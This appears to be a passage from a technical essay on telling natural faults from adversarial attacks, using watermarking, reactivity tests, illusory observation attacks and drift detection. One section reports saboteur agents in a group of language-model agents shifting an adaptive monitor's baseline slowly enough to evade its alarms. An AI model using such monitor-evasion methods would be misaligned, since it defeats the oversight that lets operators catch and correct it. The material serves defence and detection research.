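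Those tests show only individual runs, not detection rates. Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, measured rates for an earlier design with filters at both ends. In 100 simulated runs, it detected 95–96% of attacks on actuators, 90–99% of attacks on sensors and 92–96% of faults, depending on which problems occurred together. The design relies on the attacker not being able to reach all the channels between the two sets of filters. They also tried an older attack detector on a plant with a faulty actuator and no attacker, and it reported an attack.

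The dual framework has more trouble with the last two rows of the table. When the attacker lowers the command and leaves the readings alone, both alarms go off, and the rule reports a fault as well as an attack, although the heater is fine. The faked fault, in which the attacker takes 2 degrees off the reading and 1 kW off the command, is worse. The tank stays at 60 degrees, but the controller receives exactly what it would with a weak heater, and the plant-side detector raises no alarm.

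*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of attack, which targets the fault alarm rather than the plant. Li, Ding and colleagues warn that it can flood operators with false alarms and reduce production. It can also trigger automatic measures against a nonexistent fault, which make the control worse.

One of their schemes runs both tests at the plant. The attack test is the same as before, but the fault test now compares the true readings with the command the plant received. For the tank, the fault test's residual is the true temperature minus (20 + 4 × the command received). This is −6 in the three rows with a weak heater, including the replay attack, and zero in the others. The tests separate faults from attacks less cleanly if a fault changes how the plant responds to commands, because an attack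 then affects the fault test too.

The plant-side attack test requires the controller's current target. If an operator raised the target from 60 to 65 degrees without updating the detector's copy of the controller, the command would be 2.5 kW higher than the copy predicts, and the detector would report an attack. Xue and colleagues therefore limit their method to targets that are zero or follow a fixed pattern. The test detects commands that depart from the expected rule, whether they come from an operator or an attacker.

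### Different access

Two-ended detection works because a heater fails after the command has arrived, while a network attacker changes the command before it arrives. Temperature alone would not distinguish the two. The form of a change is evidence of its cause only when the possible causes have different access to the system. If they have the same access, the likelihood ratio is one and the agent has only the base rate to go on, which is nearly the situation with the shopping agent's new login page.

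Ahsan and colleagues apply the same idea to software that manages small power sources such as rooftop solar panels. They compare one measurement at the device in the field, in the network packet that carries it, and in the log of the program that uses it. In their example of a fault, the value was abnormal but identical in all three places. In an attack on the network, it was about 1.16 million at the device and 1.43 million in the packet and the log. In an attack on the program's memory, the three records agreed, and the value changed only in the program's later calculations.

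The paper's last example involves a real fault, with an abnormal value of about 1.97 million at the device. An attacker changed the value in the packet to about 1.90 million. The records no longer matched, so the analysis attributed the failure to an attack and missed the fault.

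## Testing whether the change reacts to the agent

When an agent cannot tell the cause of a change from its form, it can alter its own behaviour and see whether the change responds. A worn heater stays worn whatever policy the controller follows, and a redesigned checkout looks the same however the agent shops. If the problem shifts when the agent changes its behaviour, an adversary reacting to the agent becomes a more likely cause.

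Suppose an unexpected login appears on about half of the shopping agent's visits, and the user suspects that a thief is showing it when the agent carries a payment card. Before each of the next 20 visits, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to bring the card. The login appears on eight of the ten visits with the card and two of the ten without it. If the card makes no difference, the probability of this exact sequence of results is 0.5²⁰. If a thief shows the login on 80% of visits with the card and 20% of the others, the probability is 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, which is about 47 times as large.

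The coin flip matters because other ways of choosing when to leave the card behind can mislead the agent. If the agent left it behind only after a run of logins, the next few visits would probably look better anyway, because unusually bad runs tend to end. A fixed schedule could also mislead the agent, since a shop may ask for logins more often at weekends.

### A causal definition of an agent

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the same kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if it learned that its actions affected the world differently.

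In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse starts going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

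The full definition also requires that the adaptation disappear once the behaviour no longer has any effect. If the mouse landed on the same square whatever it chose, moving the cheese would give it no reason to choose differently.

In the login example, the page is the thief's action and the agent's policy determines what the page achieves, so changing that policy is like moving the mouse's cheese. The added condition rules out purely mechanical responses, such as a server slowing down when the agent sends more requests. The server would slow down just as much if slow pages had no consequences for anyone. But the agent can rarely test this condition, because it would have to remove the page's effects and let whoever is behind the page find out.

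### The jamming experiment

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tried a reactivity test on a simulated radio link in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The user is a learning program that picks one of 16 channels in each time slot. Only two channels are good at any moment, and in each slot the good pair moves to the next step of a fixed cycle with probability 0.95. The user is told only whether the channel it picked was good. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, while the trained user succeeds about 95% of the time, or just over 85% if it tries a random channel in a tenth of the slots to stay adaptable.

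The jammer is a second learning program that starts with no knowledge of the channels or the user. It blocks one channel per slot, then finds out whether it hit the user's channel and whether the user got through. It listens until it has learned the user's habits and then attacks. Before the user can settle on a new policy, the jammer goes silent, lets the user drift back to its old habits, retrains for 200 slots and attacks again. This cut the more adaptable user's average accuracy to 14%.

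Accuracy would also collapse if the channels themselves started following a different cycle. The user would then need to retrain, which takes a long time, so Wang and colleagues wanted a way to tell the two cases apart.

The user has two policies that were trained to behave differently. Training measured how often, under each policy, a successful choice of one channel came one, two or more slots after a successful choice of another, and made these counts overlap as little as possible. One policy ended up moving mostly between neighbouring channels, while the other usually skipped them. Training also encouraged both policies to use the same channels, because if they used separate channels, a jammer could learn a single combined pattern against both. Every 2,000 slots, the user checks its accuracy and switches policy if it is below a threshold such as 40%.

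In the second defence, the user trains its own copy of the jammer. When the copy predicts an attack on the user's preferred channel, the user picks at random from a ranked list, and more than half the time it picks a different channel.

| Defence | Accuracy under jamming | Accuracy after the channels change |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between two dissimilar policies | about 52% | almost zero |
| Predicting the jammer with a copy | about 90% | about 90% |

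Switching policies helps against the jammer, which has to relearn the user's habits after each switch. It does not help when the channels have changed, because both policies were trained on the old cycle. The copy protects the user much better, but the user recovers to the same level whether the cause is a jammer or changed channels, so the recovery has a likelihood ratio of about one and does little to identify the cause. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest switching policies first to diagnose the cause. The user then brings in the copy if accuracy recovers and retrains if it does not.

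The diagnosis took 8,000 slots in the demonstration, with the user alternating between the two policies before it brought in the copy. Its success rate during that time was 52% instead of 90%, which meant about 3,000 fewer successful transmissions.

The experiment covers one jammer and one natural change, and the natural change ruined both policies at once. A milder change might ruin only the policy in use. Accuracy would then recover after the switch, and the user would wrongly conclude that it was under attack. The user also switches only when accuracy is low, so a recovery may just mean that the jammer has gone silent. A stricter test would wait to see whether accuracy falls again. A jammer that learns the new policy will reduce its accuracy too, whereas a natural change that doesn't affect the new policy at first probably won't affect it later.

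### Watermarked commands

A reaction reveals the jammer, but the lack of one can also reveal forged sensor readings. For example, a recording of last week's tank temperatures does not respond to the controller's latest commands as a real tank's temperature would.

The abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares attackers who replay old readings to intruders who play back old security video during a break-in. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) reports that the Stuxnet malware used replay to hide its attack on the centrifuges of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) describes how one version of the malware raised the pressure in the centrifuges and another made them spin erratically.

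Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure in 2009, now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to each command:

uₖ = u*ₖ + Δuₖ

Here u*ₖ is the command it would otherwise send, and Δuₖ is a random number with a mean of zero. The controller includes Δuₖ in its prediction of the readings. Genuine readings contain the effect of the latest random numbers, while replayed ones contain the effect of old ones. The test adds up the chi-squared values z from the last w readings:

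gₖ = zₖ + zₖ₋₁ + … (w terms)

and raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold.

For simplicity, this example assumes that the tank that warms by 4 degrees per kilowatt responds at once and that the controller otherwise holds the command at 10 kW. The thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. A watermark with a standard deviation of 0.25 kW adds temperature variation with a standard deviation of 1 degree. In normal operation, the residual contains only noise and has a variance of 1. During a replay, the residual contains the old noise, the effect of the old watermark and the missing effect of the new one, so its variance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Over ten readings, g averages 10 in normal operation and 30 during a replay. A threshold of 18.3 gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

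| Standard deviation of the watermark | Chance of detecting a replay in ten readings | Added mean squared error in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 |
| 0.25 kW | 81% | 1 |
| 0.5 kW | 99.6% | 4 |

Without a watermark, the replay sets off the alarm no more often than normal operation does. But the watermark also makes the true temperature wander, and doubling the signal quadruples the squared error it causes. Engineers usually measure control cost as a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) choose the watermark that best exposes a replay within a set limit on how much it raises the control cost. In one of Weerakkody and colleagues' examples, a simulated system of four water tanks, the watermark raised the control cost by 30% with a false alarm rate of 5%.

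An ordinary fault can also push g over the threshold. To tell a fault from an attack, the controller can simulate the plant with the same watermark and check whether the real readings rise and fall with the simulated ones. With the weak heater from the earlier example, the readings are too low but still follow the watermark, whereas replayed readings do not. Weerakkody and colleagues report that this version of the test can distinguish faults from attacks. It would still have trouble with a thermometer that has stopped responding, because its readings don't follow the watermark either.

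*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cameras, using a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. A neural network predicts a compressed version of the next camera images from the watermarked commands. The system detected replayed video in 29 of 30 runs with the watermark, after a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and in none of 30 runs without it. It also raised false alarms in six of 30 runs with no attack. An alarm is therefore only about (29/30) / (6/30) = 4.8 times as likely in a run with an attack as in a run without one. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, an alarm would raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

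Stopping the robot may still be worthwhile, because a needless stop does much less harm than an injury. In a separate test under replay, the robot came within 3 cm of the person's arm in 20 of 30 runs when it kept going, and in none when an alarm could stop it.

### Forgeries that respond

Watermarking depends on keeping the watermark secret from the attacker. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) considers an attacker who can read both the commands and the sensor readings. By comparing the two over time, the attacker learns how the plant responds and separates the watermark from the rest of the command. The attacker then adds the watermark's expected effect to the forged readings. If the attacker's estimate of the watermark is exact, the residuals soon return to normal and the test fails to detect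 the attack.

Some attackers don't need to know the watermark. In the covert attack on the tank, the attacker subtracts 12 degrees from genuine readings, so the altered readings still carry the watermark's effect. Against such attacks, Weerakkody and colleagues suggest attaching to the plant an extra device whose behaviour keeps changing in a secret, random way. In their simulation of the four tanks, an attacker who knew only the statistics of those changes was easy to detect, but one who knew the changes themselves could alter the water levels considerably undetected.

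Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, take the attacker's imitation further. Their attacker watches the system, builds a model of it and then feeds the agent invented states that respond to its actions. The agent has no model of its own. It has learned only how much future reward to expect from each action in each state, with an error of at most ε. If the rewards and states it receives do not fit these expectations on average, it reports an attack. This test can guarantee detection without false alarms only if

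Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

where Φ is the smallest discrepancy that the attacker's modelling errors cause for any state and action, and γ is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later. With γ = 0.9, the discrepancy has to be more than 3.8 times the agent's own error. The agent must therefore know its environment better than the attacker does, and the training time it needs grows in proportion to the attacker's.

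A browsing agent could run a similar test by entering a deliberately wrong password. If the page accepts the password, it isn't checking the shop's records. But a thief's page can respond just as the shop's would, either by rejecting every first attempt or by passing each password on to the real shop and relaying the answer.

### Attacks that do not react

A reactivity test would miss many attacks because nobody is adjusting them in response to the agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, the thief's page stays the same whatever one visitor does, but the thief may rewrite it next month if too few visitors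 fall for it. A single agent will rarely see that happen, and its own behaviour hardly affects the total number of visitors who fall for the page.

The absence of a reaction is only weak evidence that a change is natural, because an attack written in advance doesn't react either. Suppose that nine in ten attacks are written in advance, that the test detects a reaction in 80% of the others, and that natural changes never react. The probability of seeing no reaction is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 under an attack and 1 under a natural cause. Seeing no reaction therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.92, which barely changes them.

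An adversary that can react may choose not to. Wang and colleagues' jammer has a silent mode, and one designed to wait longer could stay silent until the user stopped testing, though it would do no harm while it waited.

An adversary can gain more by faking a reaction. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a plan, such as how often guards visit each building, and an attacker sees the plan and responds. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants can try several plans and learn from the responses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) shows that the attacker can mislead the defender by responding as a different type of attacker would. The attacker often does best by imitating a type whose gains are exactly the defender's losses. The defender then chooses the plan with the least bad worst case, even though another plan may work better against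 the real attacker. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses the same deception in games where one party commits first and the other responds.

### Reactions without malice

The opposite error is to treat every reaction as an attack. Kenton and colleagues give, as an example of an agent, a firm that sets prices based on how price-sensitive its customers are. If the shopping agent starts buying coffee at any price, the price may rise even though no one has attacked it. Drivers who all follow the same route advice slow one another down. In fraud detection, deploying a classifier can change the data it later receives.

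Websites react to agents too, often because of access rules. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, 2026) compared the pages that sites serve to declared AI agents and to ordinary browsers. About one in five sites refused an agent that gave its name but would have served it if it had presented itself as a browser. A few intermediaries were behind most of these refusals, which no published policy mentions. Most of the refusing sites admitted a fetcher whose identity they could verify. If an agent changed its declared name and the page changed, it would be right to conclude that the site was reacting to it, but usually wrong to conclude that a thief was responsible. Chen notes that the same mechanism could serve deceptive pages to agents, so the agent also has to check the content it receives.

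Whether the reaction helps or harms the agent is weak evidence of intent. The friend in the green room reacts as much as the foe in the red room, but the agent gains from it. A harmful reaction doesn't prove hostile intent, because a rising coffee price also hurts the agent. The likelihood ratio depends on how often surroundings with no hostile intent react in the same way, and in a busy market they do so most of the time.

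### The cost of probing

The policies that are most informative about a change rarely get the highest reward. In the jamming experiment, the two dissimilar policies scored 80.5% and 71.5% with no jammer present, while the user's normal policy scored about 95%.

*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) measures how much sooner an agent detects a change if it gives up some profit, using a simulated warehouse with room for five items. Normally, the most profitable policy is to keep little stock, but an agent with two items on the shelf cannot tell a day when customers want two from a day when they want five. Keeping the warehouse full costs more but lets the agent see demand more accurately. When average demand rose from two items a day to four, the agent took an average of 19 days to detect the change with a full warehouse and 175 days with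 the most profitable policy. When demand fell from 4 to 1.8, the delays were 96 and 228 days.

Chen and colleagues therefore probe only on suspicion. Their algorithm keeps a running sum of how far income departs from normal. While the sum is small, the agent follows its profitable policy. When the sum passes a first threshold, the agent probes by filling the warehouse. When it passes a second, the agent concludes that demand has changed and starts learning again. This earned more overall than using a single threshold without probing. The algorithm detects changes, not their causes, but an agent could use the same two thresholds to decide when to test for a reaction. Online learners can similarly switch to an algorithm built for adversaries after a failed check.

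Probing can also teach the adversary about the agent's defences. A user that alternates between two policies lets the jammer observe both, and once the jammer has learned them, it could recognise each switch and respond at once. An adversary can learn watermarks in a similar way. Weerakkody and colleagues describe an insider who knows the plant and uses some old commands and readings to work out the past watermarks. If the controller draws its watermarks from a simple random number generator, the insider can then calculate the generator's secret settings and predict every later watermark until someone changes those settings.

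## Attacks built to look like chance

An insider who can predict the watermark knows what the controller will treat as normal. An adversary with that much knowledge can try to make an attack look exactly like chance. Suppose the coffee shop's sessions expire at random, so a genuine login page appears on one visit in 20. A thief who can tell when a session has expired could replace the real page with a perfect copy on only those visits. The agent would still see what looks like the same login page on one visit in 20, so it could not detect the attack from the page and its timing alone.

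### The limit on detection

Any test for attacks sorts possible observations into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. If every observation is exactly as probable with the attack as without it, the test's detection rate equals its false alarm rate, whatever threshold the designer chooses. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of one, so it is no evidence of an attack. The attacker who imitates a weak heater by lowering its command already achieves this if a weak heater is the only other possible cause.

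Most attacks fall short of a perfect match, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much. In words, it is the average log likelihood ratio of an observation, taken over the observations that occur when there is no attack. If P gives the probabilities without the attack and Q the probabilities with it, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible observations x. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical. Otherwise, it is the average amount by which each ordinary observation lowers the log odds of an attack.

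The divergence also limits how fast any test can work. For a test with false alarm rate α and detection rate D that uses n independent observations,

α log(α/D) + (1 − α) log[(1 − α)/(1 − D)] ≤ n · KL(P‖Q)

With α = 5% and D = 95%, the left side is 2.65 in natural logarithms, so the test needs at least 2.65/KL observations, or 265 if the KL divergence is 0.01. Real tests usually need more than this minimum.

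*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies this measure, taken from research on hidden messages, to attackers who falsify what an agent observes. The paper calls an attack illusory if it does as much damage as possible while keeping the divergence below a chosen limit, and perfect if the divergence is zero. The divergence covers whole sequences of observations and actions, so each false observation also has to follow plausibly from the one before.

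### The price of staying hidden

Their simplest example lasts one step. The world is in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. The victim receives a report of the state and chooses between two actions, one of which is right in each state. The right action pays 2 in the first state and 1/2 in the second, and the wrong action pays nothing. With honest reports, the victim's expected return is

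1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed reports the wrong state every time, so the victim always chooses the wrong action and earns 0. But the victim now sees the first state reported in 2/3 of rounds instead of 1/3, and will notice if it keeps count.

The undetectable attacker always misreports the first state, where the victim has most to lose, and misreports the second state half the time. The reports name the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as before. The victim chooses correctly only when the second state occurs and the report is honest, so its expected return is

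2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6

An attacker that stays hidden gives up 1/6 of the possible damage. It can also choose a strategy between staying hidden and doing the most damage. In the table, the attacker always misreports the first state, and the last column applies the bound above with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

| Share of second states misreported | Reports naming the first state | Victim's expected return | Minimum rounds to detect |
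|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.17 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 280 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.08 | 47 |
| 100% | 67% | 0 | 12 |

An attacker who needs only 40 rounds could therefore misreport 75% of second states without much fear of this test.

The attack depends on the world's randomness. If the first state always occurred, a single report of the second would expose the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues show a similar constraint in a small gridworld, where the attacker falsifies the agent's position to lure it into lava. A conventional attack, which changed the observations as little as possible, made the agent appear to jump diagonally after a step forward. The illusory attacker reported only positions that the agent's moves could have produced. From one of the two starting cells, no such series of reports could lead the agent into the lava, so the attacker left it alone.

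### Illusory attacks on simulated machines

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested illusory attacks on four standard control tasks. In one, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The perfect attack first shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting position, which is just as likely to occur. The attacker then simulates the task from that false start, using the agent's actions, and sends the agent the simulated readings. The real pole falls because the agent is responding to the simulated one.

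A second version learns its attack by trial and error. The attacker is rewarded when the victim loses, but is penalized when a false reading doesn't follow from the previous false reading and the victim's last action. Training raises the weight of the penalty when the attack is too easy to detect and lowers it when the attack is harder to detect than it needs to be.

The table compares both with SA-MDP, an earlier attack that learns to do damage without trying to avoid detection. Each cell gives the victim's average reward and, in brackets, how often an automated anomaly detector raised an alarm. SA-MDP and the learned attack had the same limit on how far they could alter a reading.

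| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

Staying hidden reduced the damage by very different amounts across tasks. In CartPole, the learned attack did almost as much damage as SA-MDP. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged machine runs, it did about two thirds as much. In Hopper, where the machine has one leg, the perfect attack did only 16% as much. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the hopping motion hardly depends on what the agent observes. The perfect attack also follows a fixed procedure and does not search for the most harmful false observations.

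The learned attack on HalfCheetah never set off the detector, although normal operation did in about 3% of episodes. At that rate, 100 normal episodes in a row would pass without an alarm only about 4% of the time, so a defender who counted alarms over many episodes might find their absence suspicious.

In a small study, ten graduate students watched 42 short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked as different 34% of the clips without an attack, 32% of those with the learned illusory attack, 81% of those with SA-MDP, and 83% of those with another conventional attack. With only ten people watching short clips, the study could not have detected a small difference between the illusory attack and no attack.

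The tasks, agents and detector are several years old. A better detector might catch more of the learned attacks, because they leave some trace, but no detector could catch the perfect attacks from the same readings.

### Drifts that cancel out

An attacker doesn't have to match the whole distribution if the detector looks at only part of it. Many drift detectors compare the data in two windows of time, a reference window and a recent one. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out which changes such detectors miss even with unlimited data. They mix two kinds of data in proportions that vary over time:

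Dₜ = f(t) · P + (1 − f(t)) · Q

Here f(t) is the share that comes from P at time t. The detector misses the drift whenever the average of f is the same in both windows of every pair it compares.

The patterns a detector misses depend on which time windows it compares. A detector that compares each week with the week before misses any pattern that repeats weekly. One that keeps a fixed reference period misses a later pattern that repeats once per window and has the same average as the reference. If the reference starts with an initial period and grows as new data arrive, the detector misses any variation during the initial period, provided the data then stay constant at that period's average.

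Hinder and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. Each detector computed p-values, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, so a value near zero signals drift. On a stream whose pattern repeated every 100 samples, a detector with two adjacent 100-sample windows missed the drift. Its smallest p-value was between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80% of runs. A detector with a growing reference computed values of 0.00 on the same stream.

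The results were reversed on a stream that varied only during its first 100 samples. The growing reference missed the drift, with smallest p-values again between 0.27 and 0.39, and the adjacent windows caught it. Running both detectors leaves an attacker far fewer options, because a drift has to evade each of them. With unlimited data, the pair would miss no drift, because a pattern that repeats every 100 samples and stays constant after the first 100 is constant throughout.

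These drifts are hard to use for an attack that starts after monitoring begins. Theft every Sunday follows a weekly pattern, but the first week with a theft still differs from the week before. The thief has to start stealing before the first comparison or get past the detector once.

Engineers can use the same blind spot deliberately. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly the leak when it used one-week windows. One-week windows would also hide someone who had been drawing water every Sunday since before monitoring began.

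### Slow attacks on adaptive monitors

An attacker can also escape notice by making a change so slowly that the monitor's baseline shifts with it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this problem in groups of AI agents that learn from one another. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, computes the mean and standard deviation of a set of reference measurements and raises an alarm when a new measurement is more than k standard deviations from the mean. A fixed chart always uses the same reference measurements, while an adaptive chart uses the most recent ones.

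The group had five agents, all running the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with the answers to some of the 50 questions and learned the rest by asking the other agents. Forty questions had permanent answers, and the answers to the other ten changed from time to time. At each step, the monitor asked all the agents the questions and reduced the differences between their answers over time to a single number.

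A fixed chart based on steps 100 to 300 raised repeated alarms afterwards, although the agents were only adapting to a changing world. An adaptive chart based on the latest 200 steps raised few alarms.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent a saboteur. Starting at step 400, it answered with a planted phrase with a probability that rose to 75%. The adaptive chart raised several alarms when the rise took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the measurements, which mostly stayed within them. The honest agents' accuracy also settled at a lower level after the slow attack than after the fast one.

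They repeated the comparison 100 times with a simple answering rule in place of the language model. With k = 5, the measurements went outside the limits hardly more often under the slow attack than under no attack. With k = 2 and k = 3, the slow attack caused fewer alarms than a rise over 100 steps.

For example, suppose a tank's thermometer gives one reading per second, with noise of 1 degree (one standard deviation), and the chart compares each reading with the last 200, using k = 3. An attacker adds an error to the readings that grows by 0.001 degrees per second. The average reading in the window is about 100 seconds old, so the error puts the current reading only 0.1 degrees above the window's mean, far below the 3 degrees needed for an alarm. After 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, the thermometer is off by 10 degrees and the alarm rate has barely changed. A fixed chart would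 by then raise an alarm at almost every reading.

Helm and colleagues prove that, given enough saboteurs, such attacks can shift the group by any amount up to a ceiling. As the saboteurs spread the same number of false answers over a longer period, the alarm rate approaches its normal level. A cumulative sum such as CUSUM has the same weakness if it takes its baseline from recent data. The proof assumes that measurements without an attack are independent and keep the same distribution, which was not true even in the simulations.

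They also conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every adversary. A fixed chart will eventually register a slow attack, but it will register slow learning in the same way. If the two produce the same measurements, the limit on detection applies to telling them apart, even when it is clear that something has changed.

Larger simulations, again without language models, had up to 100,000 agents. In one setting, where the agents had 500 questions and an average of 999 contacts each, 100 saboteurs (0.1% of the group) got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the honest agents. The monitor was no more active than in matching runs without saboteurs. With ten saboteurs and nine contacts per agent, the phrase reached only 1% of the honest agents.

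With 50 questions, a single saboteur reached every honest agent in groups of every size. In groups of 1,000 or more, this made alarms 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent as normal, so an alarm was only weak evidence of a saboteur, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1.8.

The saboteurs in these experiments all repeated one phrase, which anyone reading the answers could have spotted, while the chart tracked only a summary. Varied and plausible wrong answers would be harder to spot by reading. But Helm and colleagues note that a monitor with access to the agents' reasoning or memories might detect the attack sooner.

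### What the attacker does not control

The limit on detection applies to a particular set of observations, so the defender's main option is to add one that the attacker cannot falsify. The one-step example assumes that the victim doesn't learn its payoff during the attack. If it did, it could check the reports against the payoffs and notice that their usual relation had changed, even though the reports were distributed as usual. The right action always pays something, so an honest report never leads to a payoff of zero. Under the otherwise undetectable attack, two reports in three are false and lead to a payoff of zero, so the victim would discover the attack within three rounds with a probability of 96%.

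Outcomes often arrive late or are hard to check. If the victim could verify only one round in 20, chosen at random, it would need 30 rounds on average to find the first false report. By then it would have lost 25 of the 30 points it could have expected. Random choice matters here too, because an attacker who knew which rounds the victim would check could report truthfully in those.

The extra observation also has to be informative. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the CartPole agent against an attacker that could not alter one of the agent's observation channels. The agent earned more than ten times as much reward when that channel showed the pole as when it showed the cart. In another of their gridworlds, the attacker could move the apparent position of two landmarks but not of the walls. The agent followed the landmarks to the wrong place, although it could have noticed that their distance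 from the walls had changed.

For the group of learning agents, an answer key can serve as the second channel. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, so an operator who kept a copy of those answers outside the group could measure accuracy directly. Accuracy fell during the slow attack, while the adaptive chart raised few alarms. The operator would need another independent source to check the ten questions whose answers changed.

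Authentication protects a channel that the attacker could otherwise reach. A sensor can attach a cryptographic signature to each reading so that the controller can verify that nobody altered it on the way. The signature must also cover the time, or an attacker could replay old signed readings. Signing doesn't help against someone who cools the thermometer with ice, because the sensor will sign the false temperature. In the login example, the web address offers similar protection, because the thief can copy the shop's page exactly but normally cannot serve it from the shop's address.

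Securing the observations also makes it easier to plan a defence. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider attackers who limit themselves to manipulations that would not arouse suspicion. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can find the best such attack efficiently with standard planning methods. For the agent, finding the policy that does best against the worst of these attacks is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so no known method solves every case efficiently. If the attacker can change only states, actions or rewards, McMahan and colleagues show that the agent can efficiently compute the best policy among those that depend only on the current observation.

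## Acting well without knowing the cause

An agent that cannot detect an attack can still limit the damage. In the one-step example with false reports, a victim who trusts the reports earns an average of 1 if they are honest, 1/6 under the undetectable attack, and 0 if the attacker always lies. If the victim instead ignores the reports and always takes the action that suits the first state, it earns an average of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 whatever the attacker does. No policy can guarantee more, because the attacker could send reports that carry no information.

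Ignoring the reports is the minimax policy here, which means its worst outcome across a stated set of possibilities is less bad than any other policy's. The victim can follow this policy without knowing whether anyone is tampering with the reports, but gives up a third of its income whenever nobody is.

### Control against the worst disturbance

Robust control applies the same idea to machinery. It treats control as a game in which the controller picks a command and an imaginary opponent then picks the most harmful disturbance. The opponent represents anything the model leaves out, such as a worn part, a draught or an attacker.

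Suppose a tank's temperature is x degrees above its target. The controller changes it by u, and a disturbance then adds w. The two sides play over the quantity

u² + (x + u + w)² − γ²w²

which the controller tries to make small and the opponent tries to make large. The first term is the cost of effort and the second is the cost of the remaining error. The third charges the opponent for large disturbances, since otherwise it would choose an infinite one.

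Let γ² = 2. For a given u, the opponent does best where 2(x + u + w) − 4w = 0, which gives w = x + u. Substituting this leaves

u² + 4(x + u)² − 2(x + u)² = u² + 2(x + u)²

The controller minimises this by choosing u = −2x/3, and the opponent replies with w = x/3.

Now suppose w is random noise with mean zero and fixed variance σ², and drop the γ term. The average cost is u² + (x + u)² + σ². The noise adds σ² whatever the controller does, so the best command is u = −x/2, the same as with no noise. The opponent changes the best command because it pushes harder when the controller leaves a larger error.

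The table gives the cost of effort and error when the tank is 6 degrees too hot.

| Disturbance (degrees) | Ordinary command (−3) | Robust command (−4) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | 16 |
| 0 | 18 | 20 |
| +2 | 34 | 32 |
| +6 | 90 | 80 |

The robust command has a lower cost than the ordinary command only if the disturbance w heats the tank by more than 1 degree. Under zero-mean noise of any strength, its cost is 2 higher on average. But its cost never exceeds 24 + 2w², whether a fault or an attacker causes the disturbance, while the corresponding limit for the ordinary command is 27 + 2w².

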